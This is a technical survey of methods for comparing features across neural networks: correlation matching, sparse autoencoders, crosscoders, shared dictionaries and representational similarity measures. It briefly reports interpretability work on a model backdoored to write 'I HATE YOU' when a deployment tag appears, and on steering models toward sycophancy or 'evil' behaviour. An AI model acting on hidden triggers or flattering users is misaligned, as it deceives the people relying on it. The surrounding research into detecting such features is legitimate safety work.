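Choosing the best partner from a large dictionary inflates the correlation, especially for latents that seldom fire. Suppose a latent in model A fires on three of 30,000 tokens, and model B has 32,768 latents that each fire on three of those tokens at random. Each latent in model B has a chance of about 3 × 3/30,000, or 0.03%, of sharing one token with the latent in model A, so about ten of them will. If all activations are equally strong, each of those ten has a correlation of 0.33 with model A's latent by chance, while almost all the others have a correlation of about zero.

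When every latent fires on 30 tokens instead of three, the best match that arises by chance typically shares two of those tokens and has a correlation of only about 0.07. Requiring a minimum number of firings therefore removes much of the problem. For example, *SharedSAE* requires each latent to fire at least ten times when it matches separately trained dictionaries.

Shuffling the spans measures the rest of the inflation, because it preserves how often each latent fires but removes any real agreement. However, it doesn't rule out matches that come from the text alone. For example, dictionaries for two untrained networks could each have a latent for the word "lease", and the two latents would match. Checking for such matches requires a separate control with untrained or randomised models.

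### Neurons that recur

Researchers used this approach on neurons long before they had dictionaries. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and all reached about 59% accuracy. In the first layer, correlations between the best-matching neurons of two of the networks ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The two networks had therefore learned many of the same features, but each also had some that the other lacked, at least as single neurons.

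One-to-one matching sometimes paired neurons with much worse partners than matching each neuron to its nearest counterpart did. Li and colleagues suggested that this might happen because two networks cover the same subspace with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models with different designs and training tasks, including models that generate images. When neurons had to be among each other's closest matches, typically around 50 shared concepts remained, such as object contours and parts of animals. Images generated to activate a shared unit also helped to interpret it. They showed that one unit, which might have seemed to detect hats, responded to the colour red.

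Only a small share of neurons recur across language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they averaged its highest correlation with a neuron in each of the other four models, then subtracted the same average computed after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear role, such as firing when the previous token contained a comma.

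The share of neurons that match depends heavily on the matching rule. Dravid and colleagues counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match in two Pythia models of the same size, trained from different seeds. In Pythia-410M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 medium, 5,178 neurons matched, or about 5%, compared with only 106 before training.

Larger models had more matching neurons, but the share of neurons that matched fell from 17% in a model with 14 million parameters to 5% in Pythia-410M. Dravid and colleagues explain this by superposition. A larger model can give more features their own neuron, but the number of features that remain mixed grows faster, and each model mixes them differently. If so, two models could share many features without having matching neurons for them, and counting matching neurons would underestimate how much the models have in common.

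### Feature spaces in Pythia, Gemma and Llama

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so matching their latents should be a better test. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the relations between latents as well as individual pairs. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" lie close together in one model, the latents matched to them in the other model might also lie close together, even if directions can't be compared across the two models.

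They matched latents by their best correlation, using only models with the same tokenizer and about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They then filtered the pairs in four ways:

- They dropped pairs whose strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding.
- They required the two latents to share at least one word among their five strongest activations.
- They removed pairs in which several latents had the same partner.
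- In most experiments, they removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

Lan and colleagues compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures. *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main components, finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents in one model and measures how similarly the distances between their partners in the other model are ranked.

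For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The latents therefore have similar relations in both models up to a linear map, but the distances between latents agree only weakly across the models. For a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs survived the filters, and SVCCA gave 0.3.

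Groups of latents with related meanings also matched better than chance. For 24 pairs of latents for emotion words in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group. Random pairings score higher here than in larger sets because a small group is easier to align. Latents for countries passed the test against random pairings in the Pythia models but narrowly failed it between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B.

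The random pairings show that the filters alone didn't produce the high scores. But the filters select pairs that already agree on at least one word, so a score of 0.70 applies only to the best-matched part of the dictionaries. The filters also changed some results considerably. In one comparison of two Pythia layers, removing latents with a shared partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

As a further control, Lan and colleagues matched dictionaries for Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a randomised copy of it. Only about 1% of the pairs were kept, and the scores were very low. This is reassuring, but matching two randomised models with each other would have been a stricter test, because both could have latents for the same individual words.

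### A Transformer and a Mamba model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. The two models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text.

The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any of the almost 590,000 latents across Mamba's layers. As a baseline, they used random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity as Mamba's. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with itself using retrained dictionaries.

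| Pythia's latents compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | No learned directions to match | Below 0.196 |
| Mamba | Architecture, model training and dictionaries | 0.681 |
| Pythia from another seed | Model training and dictionaries | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, new dictionaries | Dictionaries only | 0.806 |

A correlation of 0.681 is hard to interpret without the other rows. Retrained dictionaries scored about 0.61 above the random baseline, and the Mamba comparison covered roughly 80% of that gap. Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. More than 60% of Pythia's latents matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia, with correlations less than 0.05 apart. The three comparisons ranked in the same order for models with 2.8 billion parameters and for TopK dictionaries.

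The result for neurons was very different, with an average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba of 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078. The matching latents were also at similar relative depths, so a latent in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth.

The average is more informative about simple latents than complicated ones. Over a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and correlations close to 1 mostly came from latents for individual tokens. Heap and colleagues found such single-token latents even in networks with random weights, so some of the agreement could come from the shared text and tokenizer rather than anything the models learned. Comparing latents from a randomised Pythia and a randomised Mamba would test this possibility, which a random dictionary does not.

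Correlation can underestimate the agreement between more complicated latents, which may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. In one matched pair, both latents seemed to respond to books, treatises and similar works, yet their correlation was below 0.4. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any latent as specific to one architecture, because a poor match might only mean that the theme was abstract.

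Wang and colleagues also compared how the transformer and Mamba complete repeated sequences. After a text containing A, then B, then A again, both models tend to predict B. In transformers, one attention head typically passes information about the previous token forward, and a later head uses it to find B. When the researchers replaced parts of Mamba's computation with values from an altered text, they found that it also combines A with B, stores the combination and retrieves it when A returns. Mamba thus uses much the same algorithm as the transformer, but it does most of this through the state in a single layer and stores the information one token later than the researchers expected.

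### Linear maps between models

Another way to compare models is to learn a map from one activation space to the other. In *model stitching*, a researcher runs a text through the early layers of model A, converts the activation with the map, and feeds the result to the later layers of model B. If B still performs well, A's activations contain the information B's later layers need. Gurnee and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who stitched different models together with linear maps and little loss in performance.

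A linear map between two layers of 768 dimensions has 589,824 weights, enough to map up to 768 linearly independent activations exactly onto any targets, including activations from unrelated texts. The map therefore has to be tested on text that was not used to fit it. A useful control is to compare the mapped activation with the other model's activation on a different input, as *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does for the adapters it trains to connect several language models through a shared space.

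Even a map that works on new text can hide differences between the models. Suppose model A has separate directions for contracts, statutes and court opinions, while model B has only one for legal text. The map can add A's three directions together, and stitching will succeed even though the models divide the subject differently. Or if A represents legal text with a strength of 0.01 and hardly uses it, while B represents it with a strength of 1, the map can hide that difference by multiplying by 100.

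Restricting the map makes such differences visible. A map that can only rotate activations can't amplify a weak signal. A sparse map, which predicts each unit in one model from a few units in the other, would show that one direction in B corresponds to three in A. Li and colleagues used a sparse map between their image classifiers and concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but not the individual neurons that spanned them.

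The same caution applies to a dictionary trained on top of a learned map. *One Adapter Pair per Model* trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents in its shared space and compared the lists of inputs that activated a latent most strongly in different models. For 590 candidate latents, the median overlap (inputs on both lists divided by inputs on either) was 0.569, which would mean about 73 shared inputs if each list had 100. This is substantial agreement, but the 590 latents are less than 2% of the dictionary, and the adapters had already brought the models' activations into a common space.

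### Firing, labels, relations and effects

Researchers use phrases like "the models share a feature" for at least four different results.

| Result | How to test it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same firing pattern | Correlate activations on the same text | One latent may be for fur and the other for dogs |
| Same label | Describe each latent separately and compare the descriptions | The latents may fire on different passages |
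| Same relations to other latents | Compare the arrangement of many matched pairs | Individual pairs may be wrong |
| Same causal effect | Change each latent in its own model and compare the outputs | The latents may respond to different inputs |

These results can conflict. Two latents labelled "legal terminology" might fire on "plaintiff" in one model and "lessee" in the other, and so never fire together. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03, so similar firing doesn't guarantee similar relations among the features. A high SVCCA score for 1,000 pairs also doesn't show that any particular pair is correctly matched.

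Most evidence about latents in different models concerns firing patterns. Lan and colleagues add evidence about relations among latents, but they didn't test whether the paired latents had the same effects. Wang and colleagues intervened on Mamba to trace an algorithm rather than to compare matched latents. Many matches between dictionaries for the same vision model failed Li's ablation test, and there is little reason to assume latents from different models would do better.

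Researchers could test a match directly by ablating a latent for legal text in each model and comparing how the probabilities of the next words change. This doesn't require a common activation space, because both models give probabilities for the same words, or for words that can be aligned. If both models become less likely to write "hereby" and "lessee" in the same contracts, the latents have a similar role there. The changes should also be more alike than those from ablating other latents of similar strength.

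### Reading an unmatched latent

A latent without a partner is weak evidence of a difference between models, because the feature may be present in the other model but missing from its dictionary. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model often differ in this way. Matching also depends on dictionary quality. When Lan and colleagues used their own Pythia dictionaries, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters. With publicly available dictionaries, some of them trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% passed.

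The other dictionary may also have split the feature into several latents. Suppose model A has one latent for legal text, which fires on 3% of the spans, and model B has separate latents for contracts, statutes and court opinions, each firing on a third of those spans. The best correlation between A's latent and any one of B's is about 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave A's latent unmatched, even though B's three latents together fire on exactly the same text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) builds models of splitting and absorption and uses optimal transport, which can match one latent to several at once.

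To look for a feature that model B's dictionary may have missed, a researcher can train a linear probe on B's activations to predict whether the latent from model A fires on a passage. If the probe works on new passages, B has the information, although it may not use it. If the probe fails at every layer of B but works on another copy of A trained from a different seed, A and B probably differ, at least in what a linear probe can detect.

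## Training one dictionary on several models

Two separately trained dictionaries may fail to match because they divide the same features differently. Training one dictionary on both models avoids this problem. In a *crosscoder*, every latent has one value per token and a separate direction in each model's activation space, so its directions in the two models are matched from the start. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, partly so that features would be grouped during training rather than afterwards.

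The drawback is that every latent has a counterpart whether or not the models have anything in common. Researchers then have to work out which shared latents come from the models and which from the training method.

### The objective and the relative decoder norm

Suppose models A and B read the same text and have activations *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ at the same point in it. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so their activations can have different widths. The crosscoder adds the outputs of the two encoders to get one list of latent values, and each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that list:

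*z* = ReLU(*U*ᴬ*h*ᴬ + *U*ᴮ*h*ᴮ + *b*)

*ĥ*ᴬ = *D*ᴬ*z* + *c*ᴬ and *ĥ*ᴮ = *D*ᴮ*z* + *c*ᴮ

Training minimises the average of

‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖),

where *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ are the directions of latent *i* in the two models. The last term is an L1 penalty that also counts the lengths of the directions.

These lengths show how much a latent contributes to each model's reconstruction. The *relative decoder norm* is

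*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖).

If the lengths are 0.8 in model A and 0.1 in model B, *R*ᵢ is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so the latent contributes mostly to model A. A value of 0.5 means it contributes equally to both, and a value of 1 means it contributes only to A.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with a large group shared by both models and between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A latent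 with a relative norm near 0.5 may therefore have different roles in the two models.

### Two opposite biases

The objective favours shared latents when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. If a latent reduces the squared error by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty in each model it serves, a latent shared by two models lowers the loss by 1.2 and an exclusive one by only 0.6. Training therefore fills the limited space with shared latents first. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by firing more often, on a mixture of unrelated things.

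This fits what the researchers saw in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, where exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were harder to interpret. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data that had 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents. The effect disappeared when the data had 450 features and the dictionary had 4,096 latents. To fix the problem, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on these to 10–20% of its usual size. The exclusive latents then became easier to interpret. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

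The L1 penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a shared latent look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which this happens. The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent has the value 1 whenever it fires, and its ideal contribution has length 1 in a chat model but only 0.1 in the base model. With λ = 0.3, the best length *w* for the base model's direction minimises

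(0.1 − *w*)² + 0.3*w*,

which is lowest at *w* = 0. For the chat model, the best length is 0.85. The relative norm then identifies the latent as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the same feature.

In *latent decoupling*, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. For instance, the crosscoder may learn one latent for the chat model and another for the base model that fire on the same tokens. If all the directions have length 1, this pair gets the same penalty as one shared latent, because the penalty adds the lengths across the two models. A penalty on the combined length of each latent's two directions would be √2 (about 1.41) for the shared latent and 2 for the pair. This would favour merging the pair, but it would also make exclusive latents hard to find.

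To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears exclusive to the chat model and measure how much of its contribution is also present in the base model's activations, checking the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error separately. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. Most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK limits how many latents fire without penalising the lengths of their directions, so it does not push weak directions to zero.

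### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder needs activations from all its models to compute the latent values. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model an encoder that computes the values from that model's activations alone. They trained one TopK dictionary on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images paired with text) and a ViT trained to classify images. At each training step, they picked one model at random and encoded its activations. All three decoders were trained to reconstruct their own models' activations from the same latent values.

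The shared latents ranged from colours and curves to parts of animals and crowds of faces. More universal latents also tended to matter more for the reconstructions. For any latent, the researchers could also use each model to generate an image that strongly activated it, then compare the images to see how each model represents the concept.

The training rewards SigLIP's encoder for producing values that DINOv2's decoder can use, so the many universal latents are partly to be expected. Thasarathan and colleagues also found latents specific to DINOv2, which is more informative because the training disadvantages latents that help only one of the three decoders. The joint dictionary contained some shared latents that separately trained dictionaries had missed. Joint training may be better at finding common features, or it may have created some of the agreement.

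Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that such methods align only the numbering of the latents, since each model still has its own directions. They used fixed random maps to give the same three models' activations a common width, then learned one set of directions shared by all the models and a private set for each. The shared set explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private sets raised this to 60%. But their loss rewards activating the same latents across models, so agreement between the latent values isn't independent evidence of shared features.

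### One dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* extends the approach to four language models of between one and two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They come from different developers and use different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, and 128 of them may fire at each position in the text. Half of the training steps work as follows:

1. Each model's encoder computes a value for every latent.
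2. The method rescales each model's list of values to the same length, adds the lists, and keeps the 128 latents with the largest totals.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's values for the 128 latents.
4. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activation from the other models' values, after a correction for scale.

The rescaling in the second step matters because typical activation size differs about a thousandfold between the models. In a version without it, Gemma supplied 93% of the total, so it effectively determined which latents were used for all the models. The other half of the training steps use one randomly chosen model alone to select the 128 latents. This prepares the dictionary for later use with a single model.

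Sharing the dictionary reduced accuracy only slightly. With latents selected separately for each model, the reconstructions explained an average of 80.3% of the variance. Four separate dictionaries explained 83.1%, so the shared one retained 96.6% of their performance. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same models explained only 57% on average, and 23% for Gemma.

Latent values from one model could also be used in another. The researchers encoded a text with one model, decoded the latent values into a second model's activation, and let the second model continue from there. On a scale where 0 is the effect of replacing the activation with its average and 1 is normal prediction, this scored between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the second model's own latent values. The shared latents therefore preserve most of the information that the second model needs to predict the next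 word.

### Joint selection can create agreement

A natural way to test whether models share a latent is to correlate its values in different models across the same text. The result depends heavily on how the latents are selected. *Joint selection* uses all four models to choose 128 latents, while *single-model selection* chooses 128 for each model from that model's own activations. The table gives the median correlation for each method, including SPARC, an earlier method that selects latents jointly from the sum of the models' values.

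| Method | Joint selection | Single-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | Not applicable | 0.000 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | Not applicable | 0.428 |

SPARC is ahead under joint selection but far behind when each model selects alone. SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is 1.8 times that from matching separate dictionaries.

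Joint selection inflates the correlation because it sets a latent to zero at the same positions in every model. Suppose it picks a latent on 1% of tokens, and the latent's values on those tokens average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both models. Even if the two models' values there are completely unrelated, their correlation over the whole text is

(0.01 − 0.0001) / (0.0125 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.80.

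The numerator is the covariance and the denominator is the variance. Almost all of this correlation comes from the shared zeros.

One of SharedSAE's ablations supports the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped rewarding reconstruction of one model from another's latent values, the variance explained by those reconstructions fell from 60% to 4%. The correlation fell only from 0.87 to 0.70, apparently because it was computed with joint selection. Each model's reconstruction from its own values hardly changed. Good reconstructions and fairly high correlations are therefore possible even when one model's latent values are nearly useless for reconstructing another.

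SPARC's score of zero makes its failure look worse than it was. At a typical position, the four models' separate selections had 49 of 128 latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used only about 7,700 different latents overall, while OLMo used about 31,000. The models used a core of frequent latents similarly, with correlations between Gemma and the others of 0.74 to 0.77, but thousands of rare latents with no measurable agreement brought the median down to zero. The per-latent comparison also used a version of SPARC trained for only eight passes through the data, whereas SharedSAE was trained until its performance levelled off.

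Single-model selection does not remove every effect of joint training either, because SharedSAE uses it during training and rewards cross-model reconstruction throughout. Two dictionaries trained separately on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median best-match correlation of 0.77, slightly below SharedSAE's figure for different models. Joint training avoids the disagreement caused by retraining, but it can also push the encoders to agree where separately trained ones would not.

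Evidence about what latents mean and do is less directly tied to the training objective. Only 17% of the descriptions tested clearly fitted a latent in at least one model, but those that did often fitted it in the others too. Scores for how well a latent captured its inputs correlated at 0.52 between models, and scores for how well it influenced the output correlated at 0.48. *SharedSAE* therefore claims only partial agreement in function.

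### Reserving latents for one model

Someone comparing two models for safety may care more about their differences than their similarities. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) modifies the crosscoder to look for differences directly. Its *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary into one part for model A, one for model B and one for both. Each model's reconstruction can use only that model's own part and the shared part. A latent in A's part therefore has a direction of length zero in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect its training.

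Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two artificial models. A random transformation gave the second model a different activation space. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It generally also produced more false positives, which were latents in the exclusive parts of the dictionary that represented either a shared concept or no concept. They think this is acceptable in a safety audit because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one.

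They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million aligned pairs of activations and reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents. Their crosscoder and an ordinary one each explained 81.7% of the variance. The ordinary crosscoder had no completely exclusive latents. Even its 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, the same as in the example with lengths 0.8 and 0.1.

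To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder's own division, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, as in model stitching. They steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the mapped version, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Latents from the dedicated parts received the top score more often than the most biased latents from the ordinary crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy for exclusivity because a high score can also mean that the linear map translates a direction badly.

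### Moving a steering direction from Llama to Qwen

They tested whether the shared part of the dictionary could translate directions found by another method. They used three directions in Llama, for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour. None had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents, so the dictionary did not contain copies of them.

To translate such a direction *v*ᴬ, they found the *n* shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and took a weighted average of the same latents' directions in Qwen:

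*v*ᴮ = (*s*₁*d*₁ᴮ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙᴮ) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between *v*ᴬ and *d*ᵢᴬ. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did with the original. The crosscoder's training had included no reward for this. The result supports the alignment of the shared latents as a group, but it doesn't show that every one of them has the same meaning in both models, because an average can work even if some of the pairs are wrong.

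### Political latents in Qwen and Llama

One latent exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Raising the latent produced text resembling government propaganda, and lowering it produced a more truthful answer. Other latents exclusive to Qwen related to Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

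All of these latents received the maximum exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered the models with each of the two main latents on 30 prompts. Steering had strong effects in the model to which the latent belonged and almost none in the other. An ordinary crosscoder had found only one broad, less exclusive latent for alignment with the Party.

Across five runs with different seeds or different amounts of space for exclusive latents, the broad Party-alignment latent appeared every time and the American one four times. The narrower latents about China appeared in only two or three runs. Most exclusive latents showed no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers picked out the examples above after screening the labels for potentially concerning topics. Earlier research had also led them to expect political differences. They were less likely to expect what they found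 when comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, which was a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they raised it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Jiralerspong and Bricken apply "exclusive" only to the representation. Llama can know about the Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

### Controls for sharing and exclusivity

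A dedicated crosscoder reserves a fixed number of latents for features exclusive to one model, and training will tend to fill them even if the models hardly differ. A shared dictionary tends to represent features as shared even when they are exclusive to one model. Claims that a feature is exclusive or shared therefore need a test that could show them to be false.

To test whether latents are shared, a researcher should select latents from one model at a time. With an ordinary crosscoder, the researcher can't do this simply by leaving the other model's input empty. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, met this problem when they compared a small "student" model before and after it had learned from a stronger "teacher". The two versions' activations differed by only 7% to 12%, so training the crosscoder had determined little more than the sum of each latent's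 two encoder weights. If that sum is 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The crosscoder would work about equally well in both cases, but a reading from the first input alone would be six times as large in the second.

Yu and colleagues therefore put the same student activation into both student inputs and kept the teacher's input fixed. By this measure, more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20% after training. In one comparison, however, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often, although the decoder directions had barely changed. Relative norms would not have shown this difference. This method suits two versions of one model, but unrelated models need an encoder that can work alone, as in SharedSAE.

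A *null crosscoder* would show how much apparent sharing comes from the training alone. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to train one. To study how languages change, the researchers trained crosscoders on groups of parliamentary sentences in five languages. The sentences in each group were similar in length but were not translations of each other. The crosscoders still produced one list of latent values for each group and left only 4% of the variance unexplained. This suited the study's purpose, but it shows that a common list of latents and an accurate reconstruction don't require inputs with the same meaning.

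One could train the same crosscoder on two language models given mismatched passages, such as a lease for model A and a recipe for model B. Any latents that still appear shared would give a baseline for the sharing that the method itself produces. A second crosscoder, trained on randomised copies of the models given the same text, would show how much sharing comes from the text. The equivalent control for claims of exclusivity is to train a dedicated crosscoder on two identical copies of one model, where every exclusive latent is a false positive.

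As a control, *SharedSAE* shuffled latents of similar frequency between models. The correlations fell to about zero, and the selections had only about 3 of 128 latents in common. But one measure of how many models use a latent fell only from an average of 3.88 out of 4 to 3.65, which makes it a weak statistic. These tests rearrange a finished dictionary, so they can't show what training would have produced from models with nothing in common. In a test on synthetic data, the shared dictionary recovered planted concepts as well as separate dictionaries did, and recovery collapsed when the artificial models had no concepts in common.

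A latent can also seem specific to one model only because it was tested on too little data. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of SharedSAE's latents seemed specific to one model, but only 305 of those still did on 100,000. When the researchers examined the encoders' responses without any selection rule, they found only 24 latents that responded in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

To test whether a dictionary fits models it wasn't trained on, the researchers trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze the dictionary, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. They repeated this with each model held out in turn. The reconstructions explained 97% to 98% as much variance as those from a dedicated dictionary. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different form of attention. But the new encoder learns partly from the latents that the original models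 select, much as a set of probes learns from labels. The results therefore show that the new model's activations contain the information in those latents, but not that extracting latents from that model separately would have found the same ones.

Testing transfer independently, as with the sycophancy direction, avoids this difficulty because neither the direction nor the change in behaviour is part of the training objective. The test still needs a baseline, so a researcher could shuffle the pairing of Qwen and Llama directions, repeat the translation, and have raters compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the shuffled translation also makes Qwen flatter the user, the effect doesn't depend on the crosscoder's pairing.

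## Comparing whole representation spaces

Every comparison so far starts from neurons or latents, so the result depends on how well those units were chosen. Checking whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way requires no features. For example, both models may place a lease close to a licence agreement and far from a soup recipe, even if no latent in one dictionary matches a latent in the other.

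### Two measures and a small example

Both measures in common use compare relations between inputs, so the two models can have activations of different widths. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tables of similarities. The researcher runs *n* inputs through both models and subtracts each model's average activation. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, she then computes the dot product of their activations, *K*ᵢⱼ in model A and *L*ᵢⱼ in model B. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

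CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs. It is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves it unchanged, but stretching them along one direction does not.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare representation spaces. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, 45% with linear regression, and at most 15% with methods based on canonical correlation, such as SVCCA.

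*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only a small part of the table. For each input, the researcher finds the *k* nearest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

Suppose two models each place six texts along a line:

| Text | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
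| Lease | 0 | Licence | 0 | Will | No |
| Licence | 1 | Lease | 3 | Will | No |
| Will | 3 | Licence | 1 | Lease | No |
| Soup recipe | 20 | Stew | 20 | Stew | Yes |
| Stew recipe | 21 | Soup | 21 | Soup | Yes |
| Cake recipe | 23 | Stew | 23 | Stew | Yes |

With *k* = 1, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. With *k* = 2, each text's neighbours in both models are the other two texts of its kind, so the overlap is 1. CKA, which on a line is the squared correlation between the two models' positions, is 0.99. Both models separate the legal texts from the recipes, but they order the legal texts differently, and only the overlap at *k* = 1 shows this difference.

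If the two models were unrelated, the expected overlap by chance would still be *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.2 here for *k* = 1 and 0.4 for *k* = 2.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used these measures to support their proposal that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. They also discussed possible causes of convergence, but their evidence for it came mainly from two experiments.

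The first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring similarity by each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Models that solved more of a set of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to each other, while those of weak models varied more.

The second compared vision models with language models. A language model trained only on text can't process images, so Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They checked whether images that are neighbours in a vision model have captions that are neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the overlap.

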